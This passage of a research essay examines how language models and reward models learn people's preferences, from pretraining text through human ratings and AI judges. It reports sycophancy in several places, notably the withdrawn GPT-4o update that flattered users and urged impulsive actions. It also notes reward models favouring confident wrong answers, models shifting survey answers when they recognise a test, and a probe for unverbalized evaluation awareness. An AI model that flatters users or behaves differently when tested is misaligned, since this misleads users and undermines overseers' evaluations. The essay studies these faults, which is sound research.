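We can ask the same kind of reporter whether Ana's message is good. If "good" means that raters approve of the message, the problem does not arise, because a simulator of the raters gives the correct answer. The problem remains if "good" means that Ana would endorse the message on reflection.

The difference between a direct translator and a simulator again matters fully in cases like Fred's, where a direct translator could report that he would want box B, while a simulator of Fred as he is now would choose box A. But when Ana's endorsement of the message depends on the order of the arguments, a direct translator has no single answer to find.

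Even the concept of a tree raises some of this difficulty. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that people recognise trees by a method that a good fake can fool, and that a model needs to represent this method to predict what people will do. What is "actually" a tree might be whatever people would conclude if they kept studying biology. But those conclusions might never settle, and they would be less useful for predicting how people behave now.

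Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with clear answers that people could understand, and they consider "How good are the consequences of this action?" far outside that range. They would rather ask an AI about plain facts, such as whether people are safe and have enough to eat, and let people work out for themselves what they want.

Plain facts may not reveal manipulation, though. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, someone watches a brilliant marketer's ten-second advertisement. Five years later he decides to devote his time to making paperclips, and nothing along the way looks wrong. They tentatively suggest comparing him with versions of himself who saw other advertisements, almost all of whom would think a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome. This comparison is close to E(x) above, the share of reasonable ways of reflecting after which a person stands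 by a choice. It helps here because one version disagrees with nearly all the others, but it wouldn't help Ana if half of her possible selves agreed with her friend and half with her aunt.

### Which concept a signal picks out

A large model can learn several of these concepts at once. It can better predict the rest of a letter if it represents what the writer is asking for, what her friends will like, what she will do and what she will regret. The same model could predict that raters will like Ana's harsh draft and that Ana will wish she hadn't sent it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models represent these attitudes separately.

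If a model already has these concepts, the learner only has to select one instead of describing it from scratch. Selecting any one of 1,000 stored concepts takes about ten bits, so "good" may lose any advantage it had from being simpler. Even if the concept of the rater took ten more bits to select, predicting mistakes in 10% of the labels would make up the difference in a little over 20 comparisons. The model probably doesn't have a perfect concept of these particular raters, but a general idea of what readers like might predict many of their mistakes.

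Careful wording may not select the right concept either. If we told a model to write what is "actually good", the result would still depend on how the model interprets those words. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes the same point about describing trees to a model, where natural language "just passes the buck" to the model's interpretation of it.

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could ask people, in words, whether they mean strawberries or things that people think are strawberries. An assistant could likewise ask Ana whether she wants a message she will like tonight or one she will stand by next month. Asking would be useful even though her answer would itself be a stated preference, and she might still be angry when she gives it.

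A single model could therefore match different columns of the table depending on how someone gets a verdict from it. It might follow Ana's reflective endorsement when asked what she will regret, and her approval when asked whether the draft is good. After developers turn it into a reward model, its scores might follow the approval of raters who have never met her. Testers would have to check each way of getting a verdict separately.

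## What internet text alone teaches about people's wants

During pretraining, a model has no ratings, so it can learn what people want only from what they wrote. People write about some of their attitudes much more than others.

### What each attitude leaves in text

| Attitude | Where it appears in text | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | requests, wish lists, petitions, declarations of principle | wishes too obvious or too embarrassing to write down |
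| Revealed preference | reports of what someone did, in news stories, diaries and court records | the options the person turned down, and habits too dull to report |
| Approval on inspection | reviews, and comments under posts | how closely the reviewer looked, and everyone who had no strong reaction |
| Reflective endorsement | regrets, advice, memoirs, moral philosophy | second thoughts that people kept to themselves |

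People's statements enter the training text directly, but a choice enters it only if somebody reports it, and the report may give the wrong reason. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people believed that urgency decided when they wanted an AI to draft an email, but their choices depended more on how much effort the email would take. A model trained on their explanations but not their choices would wrongly learn that urgency was the deciding factor.

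People also choose which experiences to write about. Suppose 1,000 people send a harsh message to a relative, and 200 of them come to regret it. If 10% of those with regrets post about it and 2% of the others do, there will be 20 accounts of regret online and 16 of satisfaction. A model that estimated the rate of regret from these accounts would put it at 56%, when the true figure is 20%. If people posted about regret less often than satisfaction because it was harder to admit, the estimate would be too low. Collecting more posts of the same kind wouldn't correct either error.

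The kind of writing a model learns from matters as well. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compares how models and people write about obligation. They differ mainly in their use of expressions typical of informal writing, such as "should" and "have to", and much less in their use of "need to" and "cannot", which are common in instructions. The paper's interpretation is that models learned the language of obligation from formal text and that later training also contributed.

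A single document can follow one person through several attitudes, which ratings usually don't do. Someone asks a forum how to break with her brother, likes the wording that strangers suggest, sends it, and adds an update a month later saying she wishes she hadn't. To predict the update well, a model has to represent that a person can request a message, approve of it and send it, and still reject it later. Such posts can separate the four attitudes because they show cases where those attitudes conflict.

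Memoirs and novels do the same over longer periods. Their hindsight is imperfect evidence, since the writer knows how things turned out and may blame a good decision for bad luck. A memoir also records only one way of reflecting, so it won't show whether the writer would have changed her mind if she had met the arguments in a different order.

### Predicting what people choose

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict how people actually decide. They showed pairs of gambles to models from 2024 and asked which gamble a person would pick. They compared the predictions with human choices on 9,831 of these problems, and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning its average payoff. A 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so the rule selects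 it over a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, where 1 is a perfect match. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. The predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with those real choices, so they were informative but much too rational. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

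In a second task, the models saw which of several sets of objects a person had picked and inferred what she liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the models seem to have learned how people expect others to choose better than how people actually choose. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may contribute, since revision removes mistakes in reasoning from books and articles.

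These models are old, and the newer evidence is mixed. Bini and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a large set of experiments designed by economists and psychologists to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. The experiments measured the models' own responses, though, and a model could answer rationally while correctly predicting that people won't.

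All the models that Liu and colleagues tested had also gone through later training, so text may not be what made them expect rational behaviour. Isolating the effect of text requires models that have had only pretraining. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such models with the finished versions that the same developers had made from them. The researchers gave each model the rules of a game and everything that had happened so far, then compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "accept" and "reject" with what the human player did next.

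The 10,050 decisions came from multi-round games, such as bargaining over a sum of money. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether each product is good, and over 20 rounds the buyer learns how far to trust him. Across the four types of game, the pretrained model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

The finished versions did better on games played only once, by about four to one, and on simple lotteries, by about two to one. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. So models seem to learn a good deal from text alone about how people retaliate, return favours and lose trust, which are common in stories and forum posts, but they may learn less about how people weigh stated odds.

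The counts show which model in each pair did better, but not by how much. The 235 comparisons also aren't fully independent, because the models come from just 23 families. But the pretrained models did better in most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What choice data adds

If text already taught a model everything about how people choose, training it on records of real choices would change little. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried such training on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They collected 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices, rewrote each session as text, and trained the model to predict the choices. They then tested the resulting model, also named Centaur, on participants whose data they had left out of training.

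Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Llama without the choice data scored 0.58, specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments scored 0.56, and Centaur scored 0.44. This means they typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 56%, 57% and 64%, respectively.

A model trained only on text therefore came close to the specialist models on average, and training on choice data improved it substantially. Centaur also beat Llama on experiments unlike those it had trained on. In one, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs, and the probability assigned to their actual choices rose from about 54% with Llama to 66% with Centaur. The training added only 0.15% as many parameters as Llama already had. This suggests that Llama already contained much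 of what was needed to predict people but wasn't using it, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection from many of the same researchers, covering 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. It found that pretrained models predicted people better than the finished versions of the same models in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions. Newer generations of Alibaba's pretrained Qwen models also predicted people better than older ones did. So far, models that predict text better have also predicted human behaviour better, at least in experiments like these.

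The models learned much more about people in general than about particular individuals. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the prompt hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's responses.

Predicting a choice also doesn't establish what the person wanted. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's success as progress towards a unified theory of the mind. In the poker example, a model could predict perfectly that Alice will call without identifying what she wants. Many of the experiments involve preferences even less, such as those in which people decide whether "seaplane" is an English word.

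### Survey answers that are too tidy

Models are trained on a great deal of text about surveys, including what a good answer looks like. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality test and varied how many questions they asked at once. With one question at a time, GPT-4's answers were fairly neutral. With 20 at a time, it described itself as more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open, and as less anxious. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large.

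The models seem to have changed their answers because they were being tested. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as asking five questions together. Rewording every item in the negative roughly halved the shift in answers but did not remove it, so a tendency to agree with survey items can't explain all of it.

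Models could learn this pattern from text, because people also present themselves well on such tests, but they could also learn it in later training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. It used models from 2024 and earlier. The bias was larger in the more recent of these, but we can't infer from that how current models behave.

Answering for a particular person is harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The same people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies, with 164 outcomes such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20. It was 0.145 for twins given only 14 demographic facts,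 and 0.08 for twins given no information about the person.

The full twins scored 0.748 out of 1 on another measure, based on the distance between the two answers. That score looks better but is less informative, because answering at random scored 0.629 and the twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746. Peng and colleagues also found that twins tended to be too rational, as Liu and colleagues had found with gambles.

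A model can get people's average answers about right and still misrepresent how their attitudes relate to one another. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, had models imitate the respondents to three surveys about false claims. The surveys asked how accurate each claim was and whether the respondent would share it. People sometimes share claims they don't believe, for instance because they find them funny, but the simulated respondents' willingness to share a claim almost always matched their belief in it.

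| Survey | Correlation between belief and willingness to share, people | The same correlation, simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change, United States | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Both questions ask for a statement, so the table doesn't compare what people say with what they do. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue that the same tidiness would be a serious problem in that comparison. If models link statements to actions more closely than people do, they will at best behave as if everyone did what they said they would. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in this business, know of no test that compares simulated respondents with real behaviour outside laboratory tasks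 and economic games. Nobody seems to have shown, for example, that a simulated population that matches a survey about heat pumps can also predict who buys one.

### Wellbeing and second thoughts

Before GPT-4 came out, researchers tested whether language models represent human wellbeing without being trained to judge it. One of these models was an OpenAI model that turns a piece of text into a list of 1,536 numbers. The researchers gave it pairs of everyday events and found the single direction along which its numbers varied most. They used labelled examples only to decide which end of that direction meant "more pleasant". This method picked the event that people had labelled more pleasant 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older model trained on all of the labelled training examples, scored 74.6%.

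The 73.7% figure is the best result from many combinations of models and prompts, and a prompt that helped one model could hurt another. A critic objected more fundamentally that the test set, ETHICS, labels answers according to simplified moral theories. In his view, doing well on it has about as much to do with human values as predicting how long people will watch Netflix.

The researchers replied that they had wanted to test whether models represent such things at all, and their result does support that modest claim. But a right answer doesn't always show which of the four attitudes a model follows. In one test pair, somebody buys either a toothbrush whose bristles feel soft or one whose bristles hurt her gums. As with the soup recipe, all four attitudes favour the same option, here the soft one.

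In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six current models to predict something closer to a considered judgement, how satisfied people are with their lives. The models worked from the personal details of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. In the real data, each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with 0.22 more points of satisfaction, close to the models' predictions of between 0.24 and 0.28. But among people with similar incomes, the predictions varied much less than the real answers. The spread was 24% too narrow for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 60% too narrow for GPT-5.6 Luna.

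Such a model would be a fair guide to what usually makes people's lives go well, but it would often be wrong about someone who is miserable in comfortable circumstances. If the same held for regret, the model might correctly predict that most people in Ana's position wish they had waited, but miss the person who is still glad a year later. People's answers about life satisfaction also describe the present, so they don't show what a person thinks of a particular decision after seeing its consequences.

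Predicting regret requires some idea of how much a loss will hurt. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and a co-author, 2026) reports how models rated feelings about gains and losses. As with people, each additional dollar mattered less than the one before. But when rating one outcome at a time, the models rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size, whereas psychologists usually find that losses weigh more for people. A model that made this error about Ana would overrate the relief of leaving the partnership and underrate the pain of losing her brother.

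Few studies seem to have directly tested whether language models can predict regret, later satisfaction with a choice, or what people conclude after deliberating. Researchers have tested predictions of choices and survey answers far more. The evidence that models can predict regret and other later judgments is mostly indirect. Text contains many second thoughts, and a good predictor of text should learn something from them.

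Some of the data for a proper test already exist. Researchers could give a pretrained model each participant's original choices and the rules they accepted in Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery experiment, then ask it to predict what that participant revised. They would need to score the predictions person by person, because the model may have read the published averages. Deliberative polls would allow a similar test with political opinions.

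### Does a model just repeat the dominant theory?

One objection to taking human values from a language model is that the model will repeat the dominant theory of what people value, even if it has learned that they value something else. The worry is reasonable because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a text says, whether or not the text is true.

What a text says depends on what kind of text it is, and a pretrained model has to guess this from the prompt. Its answer is in effect an average over the possibilities:

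P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(kind of text | prompt) × P(answer | kind of text, prompt)

Suppose a model has read self-help articles and personal accounts about confronting relatives. Of those that discuss whether people regret it, 20% of the articles and 70% of the personal accounts say they do. A general question sounds like the start of an article, so the model might assign a 90% probability to an article and 10% to a personal account. The probability it gives to regret is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 25%. If the prompt instead begins "A month ago I sent my brother a message", a personal account might be 90% likely, and the probability of regret rises to 65%. The model has learned the same things in both cases, but it repeats the view most common in the articles only when the prompt sounds like the start of one.

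Several of the experiments fit the first half of the objection. Liu and colleagues' models followed people's belief that others are rational. Choi and colleagues' simulated respondents relied heavily on attitudes such as trust in science, which researchers often write about. They almost ignored who the respondent talked to, although this was in the prompt and mattered for real people. Choi and colleagues also searched an open collection of training text and found many passages that connect misinformation with those same attitudes, but they say this doesn't prove the text caused the error.

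Models also seem to rely on a general theory when describing themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scored how well models' answers about their own behaviour matched what they did. A model's answers scored 0.24, while other models' answers about *themselves* matched its behaviour better, at 0.35. The paper concludes that models have a theory of how AI systems behave and little specific knowledge of their own behaviour.

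The second half of the objection, that the model has learned more about what people want than it says, is much harder to establish. A model that ignores a person's friends may never have learned why they matter. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys came closer to human choices than its predictions for humans did. It might have had a better model of people than it used, or it might have expected monkeys to choose erratically, as people somewhat do. Centaur's improvement after a small amount of added training also suggests that it already had unused knowledge, but it learned some of what it knew from the 10 million choices in that training. Earlier work that Powdthavee cites provides better evidence. Models described the distribution of a population's answers more accurately than they could reproduce it by answering as individuals, so they had information that their individual answers didn't show.

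"Dominant theory" may also misdescribe the result, since the web contains many communities with different standards. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' advice with the norms of online advice forums. It argues that models' advice lacks the firmness any one community would expect because it draws on so many sources, and names later training as another likely cause. Ana's friend and her aunt would each give her a definite answer, but a model that had learned from both might give her an answer neither believes.

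The objection is therefore most convincing when someone asks a model outright what people value, and weaker when the model predicts how a particular person's story continues. Someone who wanted to know whether Ana will regret her message would probably learn more by having a pretrained model continue many accounts like hers than by asking it about family loyalty in general. The continuations would still over-represent the outcomes people like to write about.

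## What human ratings and AI judges add

Internet text contains traces of all four attitudes, but ratings record only approval on inspection. A reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would therefore predict what the raters approve of under the conditions in which they worked. It would predict what Ana endorses only where her endorsement matches the raters' approval.

### How the raters' conditions get into the scores

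Suppose raters in a hurry choose a flattering reply over a frank one 70% of the time, and raters who take ten minutes choose it 30% of the time. If 80% of the comparisons come from hurried raters, the flattering reply wins

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of them. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its score is then ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 higher than the frank reply's. If only 30% of the comparisons come from hurried raters, the flattering reply wins 42% of them and scores 0.32 lower. These are made-up figures, but they show that a developer could reverse a reward model's ranking just by giving the same people more time.

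Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that the company then collapsed their feedback into a single reward signal. The labels don't show whether a rater put honesty or helpfulness first.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tried to predict raters' choices in a public dataset from Anthropic. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly picked chosen answer above a randomly picked rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. None of the ten language models they trained on the text alone reached 0.74. Adding four simple measures, such as the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. Fairly superficial features therefore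 seem to help a good deal in predicting which answer raters will choose.

### Correct answers against flattering ones

The best-known evidence that ratings reward flattery comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used those labels to predict which answer raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

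In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 to score possible replies. It scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

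The 95% figure is partly due to how the researchers produced the replies. They chose each flattering reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, while people wrote the corrections without supporting detail. The 45% figure may be partly due to Claude 2's reward model being unable to identify the correct reply, since the "hardest" misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

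Human raters also usually chose the explained correction over the flattering reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had little reason to feel flattered. Their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can persuade people who lack the knowledge to check it. The raters had no internet access, and experts or raters who could consult sources might do better.

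The researchers also used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to flatter. On the hardest misconceptions, its picks were flattering about 75% of the time. Always picking a truthful reply when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the reward model picked somewhat more truthful replies. It therefore had some information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

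### Confidence, length and style

Newer reward models still have some of these faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models favoured that wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

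The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that sounded unsure. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five scored wrong answers higher when those answers sounded certain. Training a language model on such scores would teach it to leave out expressions of uncertainty.

The answers raters choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject, and an older reward model in the study rewarded length itself. The developers of several newer models had curated their data to prevent this, and some of these models preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length can shift the bias to related features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. Other researchers have found reward models that favour exclamation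 marks, as in "Sure!".

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal numbers. This didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage.

Some of these biases are stronger in the reward models than in the raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, and asked people and models which version was better. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

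A slight tendency in the ratings may be enough to cause this. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn such a weak preference into a strong one. Training it on examples that countered the biases reduced average disagreement only to 32.5%. So a reward model can fail both to track what Ana endorses and to predict what raters would approve of.

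### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. If Ana had asked this version about her brother that weekend, it might well have told her to send the message. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began fully withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours.

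The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

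OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons. Its automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model. This trial therefore relied largely on approval, which the new reward signal had also trained the model to win.

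Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They had spent more time with it than a user spends on a single rating, and they knew the company's written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy. Their reaction fits the idea that time and expertise improve judgement, although they were mainly worried about tone and style and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

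OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction could catch regrets like Ana's, but not false beliefs that users still hold.

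Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. But OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ignoring all user ratings would lose useful information. A developer could use thumbs-down ratings to find faults without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

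Many researchers have assumed that training on human preferences causes sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this with three open models that have public versions from each stage of training. They tested whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives averages across the three models, calculated from the paper's results.

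| Sycophantic responses | After pretraining | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. That training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One model's largest increase in agreeing with opinions came after preference training, when its developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

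Ratings may still have contributed earlier. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, so human approval could have reached the small models through those conversations. On an internal measure of sycophancy, the answers chosen in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models. These models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

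In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models and found that giving in to objections was largely absent after pretraining alone but present in every version with later training. In the table, by contrast, purely pretrained models gave in most. Such models are hard to test because they haven't learned to hold a conversation, and Yang and colleagues had to discard some incoherent output. Both studies are compatible with the example conversations teaching much of the flattery. If so, a developer who dropped human ratings but kept those conversations would still get a flattering assistant.

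### Judges that work from written principles

An AI judge can compare answers using principles that people wrote in advance. A rater has under a minute to react to Ana's draft, whereas the people who write a principle can discuss it for months, test it on difficult cases and revise it. If they write that an assistant shouldn't encourage people to act in anger, the judge can apply this to every draft. This could bring the target closer to considered judgement, though it would be the writers' judgement and not Ana's.

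How an AI judge interprets a principle depends on the concept of value it already has. A principle can also be about what people approve of. Under one of Anthropic's early principles, the judge had to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience, which requires predicting how that audience would react.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the more flattering version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people and the reward models in the same experiment chose it about half the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges would have made the flattery problem worse here. However, the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the flattery was blatant, with replies praising the user's "insightful question". People may notice blatant flattery more easily than subtle flattery.

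AI judges seem to agree with humans more often when they apply a specific criterion. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge deciding whether a response broke a particular written rule agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another after correcting for chance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts and AI judges compared answers from two models. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts' overall preference only 50% of the time, and a majority vote of three judges agreed 69.2% of the time. But when the experts found that an answer failed a particular criterion, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time. The judges were also stricter than the experts, so they may have agreed partly because they failed answers readily.

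AI judges may also favour writing that resembles their own. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an AI judge rated AI-written feedback higher than human raters did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. If so, a judge could reward a model for sounding like text the judge already knows, and its ratings would mostly reflect the concept of value the model had already learned from text. Using judges from different companies would help only to the extent that they learned from different text.

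Most of these studies measure a judge by how often it agrees with people. This is a poor test when approval and accuracy diverge, because a judge that corrected the raters' mistakes would score lower. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an AI judge's ranking of answers by correctness matched people's preferences in 41 of 57 comparisons. In the other 16, either the judge or the people could be wrong. To tell which, researchers need cases with a known answer, as in the experiment on misconceptions. They could also ask people again after giving them the facts and time to think.

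### What 1,500 people asked for

A developer could also base the principles on what the public says it wants. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described, in two to five sentences, how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value many of them asked for, appearing in 49% of answers. The next most common, a group of traits that included helpfulness and friendliness, appeared in 23%.

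People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let users decide, while others wanted it to give the expert consensus. A smaller group referred to science or to procedures such as peer review. Others wanted the AI to say things that are unpopular or politically incorrect. If most experts reject a claim, an AI that presented both sides as equals would satisfy the first group and fail the second. An AI judge told to prefer "the more truthful answer" would have to choose between these meanings.

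People disagreed more directly about whether an AI should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Many people also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which they can't express by choosing between two answers.

The 49% probably underestimates how many people want truthful answers, because some may have taken truthfulness for granted. All the participants were English-speaking online workers. They typically spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions, so the researchers treat the answers as what came to mind first. Two people coding the same sample agreed only moderately on which values it contained, with a kappa of 0.49.

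Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that models' frequent factual errors suggest that current training fails to identify what people want. That doesn't follow, because a developer can know that people want accuracy and still be unable to provide it. Reward models' treatment of uncertainty is better evidence of a mismatch. Respondents often asked for an AI that admits when it isn't sure, but Fein and colleagues' reward models gave correct answers lower scores for expressing uncertainty.

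## Whether models represent these attitudes separately

A reward model whose scores ignore regret may have no concept of regret, or it may have one that doesn't affect its scores. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so researchers also train simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, and change that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### Reading a model's activity and changing it

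A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each fragment of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To build a probe for regret, a researcher could collect stories about decisions, record the activations just before each story's ending, and fit the weights so that decisions people came to regret score higher. The weights also define a *direction*, because adding a positive multiple of w to the activations raises the score.

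*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for truth that reads the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The probe classified unambiguous statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. This shows that the activations contain information about truth in a simple form, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

A probe may also learn something that accompanies its target. A regret probe, for example, might respond to angry words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe that works on one dataset can also fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a direction that scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median score of 0.485 across four, when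 guessing would score 0.5.

*Steering* tests whether a direction affects behaviour. While the model is working, the researcher changes its activations:

h′ = h + αw

If adding more of the direction (raising α) makes the model more likely to predict regret, and adding a random direction of the same size has no effect, the direction influences the prediction. It could still represent something else, such as sadness, that makes a prediction of regret more likely. If steering fails, the model may still represent regret in a form that adding one direction can't change.

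### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, an assistant can agree even when it can answer correctly on its own. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) calls this sycophantic agreement and compares it with genuine agreement, where the user is right, and with praise such as "You are brilliant". The study used arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion.

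For each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the average activations without it from the average activations with it to get a direction. In the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. Praise had its own direction throughout.

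Steering mostly changed one behaviour at a time. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed how often it agreed with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed no other behaviour by more than 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. On harder questions, where Qwen3-30B agreed with users' misinformation about half the time before steering, the effects were smaller but still largely separate.

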